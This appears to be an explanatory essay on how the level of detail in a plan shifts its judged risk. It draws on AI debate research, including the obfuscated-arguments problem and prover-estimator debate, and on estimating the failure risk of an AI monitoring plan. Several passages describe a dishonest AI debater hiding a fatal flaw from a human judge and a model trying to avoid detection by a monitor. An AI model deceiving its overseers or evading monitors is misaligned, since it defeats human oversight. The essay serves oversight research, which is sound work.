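Fox and Clemen argue that partition dependence helps explain the experiment in which people judged why a car wouldn't start, and that the older explanations can't fully account for the bias. But partition dependence can't fully explain the result either. The pruned fault tree had four branches, so splitting the probability equally would have given "all other problems" 25%. The students gave it 14% or 23% and the mechanics gave it 22%, when it should have been between 44% and 61%. A bias towards 25% can't lower an estimate from 44% to below 25%, so people must also have overlooked the missing causes.

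Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports that untrained people showed the same bias when they gave lower and upper limits.

### One false claim in a thousand

A person can judge every part of an argument almost perfectly and still be wrong about the whole. Researchers found this while testing AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions that people can't judge unaided. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and keep dividing their disagreement into smaller claims, until one remains that a person can judge.

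*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes the obfuscated arguments problem, which arose in tests where people played the debaters and argued about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. The honest debater knew the conclusion was false, but could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater could say the same about a long argument that was correct, so the judge couldn't tell the flawed argument from the correct one.

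One example uses a very large number called RSA-2048. A quick test shows that the number has prime factors, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater can still claim that the number has none below some value and none above that value. One of those claims must be false, but finding out which is far harder than running the test.

Suppose the dishonest debater instead divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges and claims, for each range, that it does not contain the factor. All but one of these claims are true. A reviewer who knew nothing about the quick test might reasonably give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. Multiplying these would give the argument a 37% chance of being right, though it is certainly wrong. The quick test gives a far better answer than a careful study of the details, even though it provides no information about any individual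 range.

Checking a sample of claims helps only with arguments that can survive a few false ones. If one false claim among 1,000 is fatal, a reviewer who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of finding it. If the argument fails only when at least 100 claims are false, the same reviewer has a better than 99% chance of finding a false claim in any argument that fails. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust a long argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or if it fails only when it has many flaws.

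By analogy, an assessor who checks 50 claims in a huge safety case and finds nothing wrong has learned little if the case depends on every claim being true. The assessor would learn much more from the same check if the case rested on many separate sources of evidence.

### A debate about probabilities

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that an honest debater doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each one a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and has to predict whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person judges the last one.

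Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and give all ten no chance of being true together. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the 90% estimate is only ten points too low. If the prover hides a flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate will be wrong by about one point. The prover's reward depends on the size of these errors, so hiding the flaw earns it very little.

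Under these rules, an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and has an argument that is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability

ρ × ε

of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. For a chain in which every step is necessary, ρ is the number of steps. The monitoring plan's four steps, each with a 10% chance of failing, therefore have at most a 40% chance of failing overall, which is the same limit as the sum-of-doubts rule gives. A chain of 1,000 steps has a ρ of 1,000. But if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support the drug has a ρ of about 4, however many studies there are.

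A correct argument that isn't stable will lose, because the method can't distinguish it from a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as erring on the side of safety. A sound AI safety plan with a long chain of necessary steps could therefore fail such a review, while a plan with several backups could pass.

The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular question. The limit on the estimator's computation grows more than eightfold with each subclaim added to a round, so each round can have only a few subclaims. Three of the researchers found and corrected an error in the definition of stability in an early version of the main theorem. The researchers leave it to later work to find out whether the method helps in practice with language models.

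### Five remedies tried on one plan

A reader initially judged the monitoring plan's risk, meaning the chance that it breaks, to be 15% from its one-line description and 34% from its four steps. The table uses invented numbers to show how that reader's estimates might change with each of five possible remedies.

| What the reader does | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Judges the one-line plan | 15% |
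| Multiplies the four steps | 34% |
| Looks for ways the plan could still succeed | 32% |
| Imagines that the plan has failed | 40% |
| Allows for causes that aren't on the list | 44% |
| Takes the outside view, using past drills | 30% |
| Averages the last two estimates | 37% |

Listing ways to succeed as well as ways to fail should stop the list from favouring one side. For example, the reader discovers that a second employee rechecks every warning the first one dismisses and catches a third of the real ones, which raises the third step's chance of success from 90% to 93%. The evidence for this remedy is indirect. Hill's search planners changed their estimates slightly in opposite directions depending on which side they unpacked, which suggests that unpacking both would roughly balance. But having four categories on each side still pulls estimates towards 50%, and a list of strong reasons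 can outweigh an equally long list of weak ones.

Next, the reader imagines that a year has passed and the plan has failed, then works backwards to find out why. The reader notices that the monitor is an older version of the new model, so it may share the new model's blind spots, and lowers the estimate for the second step from 90% to 80%. In the experiment by Wiese and colleagues that recorded when people finished, planning backwards made predictions less optimistic and more realistic. Working backwards is useful because it can uncover a specific fact that somebody can check. Counting the reasons is less useful, since Biswas and colleagues found that asking people to imagine more reasons first raised and then lowered their estimates.

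The residual category needs its own estimate, but asking for one doesn't work. The students with the pruned fault tree had to estimate "all other problems", and their figure was still far too low. A record of past surprises would give a better estimate. If the company's earlier lists missed the cause of one failure in ten, the 40% covers only nine-tenths of the risk, and the total is about 44%.

Taking the outside view means ignoring the plan's details and looking at how similar plans turned out. Suppose 12 of 40 earlier drills with similar monitors failed, or 30%. With so few drills, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 16% to 44%, and a model that is actually trying to avoid detection may be harder to catch than one in a drill. This kind of correction would have helped the students who finished their theses three weeks later than they expected, but it can go too far. In the study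 of computer assignments, the students were too optimistic, but observers who had read only a student's past record were too pessimistic by a larger margin. A new kind of AI safety plan may have no similar cases, and people will disagree about which cases count as similar.

Finally, the reader has to reconcile the estimates. MacGregor and Armstrong cite a 1991 study in which people who had made two estimates by different methods usually settled on a figure between them. This is often sensible. If the true risk were 35%, estimates of 30% and 44% would be wrong by five and nine points, but their average of 37% would be wrong by only two. If both estimates were too low, the average would also be too low, but by no more than the worse estimate.

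The reader shouldn't average in the original 15% if it came from forgetting one of the steps. It is therefore better to find out why two estimates differ than to average them automatically.

Imagining failure and allowing for unlisted causes almost always raise the judged risk. A critic who used only those two remedies would get about 46% for this plan and would never find out about the second employee. The outside view and the search for ways to succeed can lower the risk as well as raise it, so a reviewer who wants an accurate estimate needs them too.

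### Testing this on safety plans

None of the experiments described so far measured how the level of detail in an AI safety plan changes its judged risk. The advice above therefore rests on studies of other subjects, none of which tested all five remedies together.

*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* suggests a quick first test for forecasts in general. Four forecasters would spend 20 minutes on each question, using a randomly chosen method, either multiplying the probabilities of separate steps or some other approach. They could make 70 forecasts in under six hours each. That is probably too few, because with 35 forecasts for each method, the share of events that happened could easily be eight percentage points higher or lower by chance, so the test would detect only a large bias.

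A test on safety plans would also need plans with known results. An AI company could describe a monitoring plan in one sentence, as four steps or as a list of possible failures, and show each forecaster only one version. The forecasters would predict how many of 100 staged dangerous actions would get past the monitor and the staff, and the company would then run the trial.

Researchers would need dozens of plans, some good and some bad, to learn which level of detail helps people tell them apart. With only one plan, the description that worried people most would look most accurate if the plan turned out to be risky, and the most reassuring description would look most accurate if it turned out to be safe.
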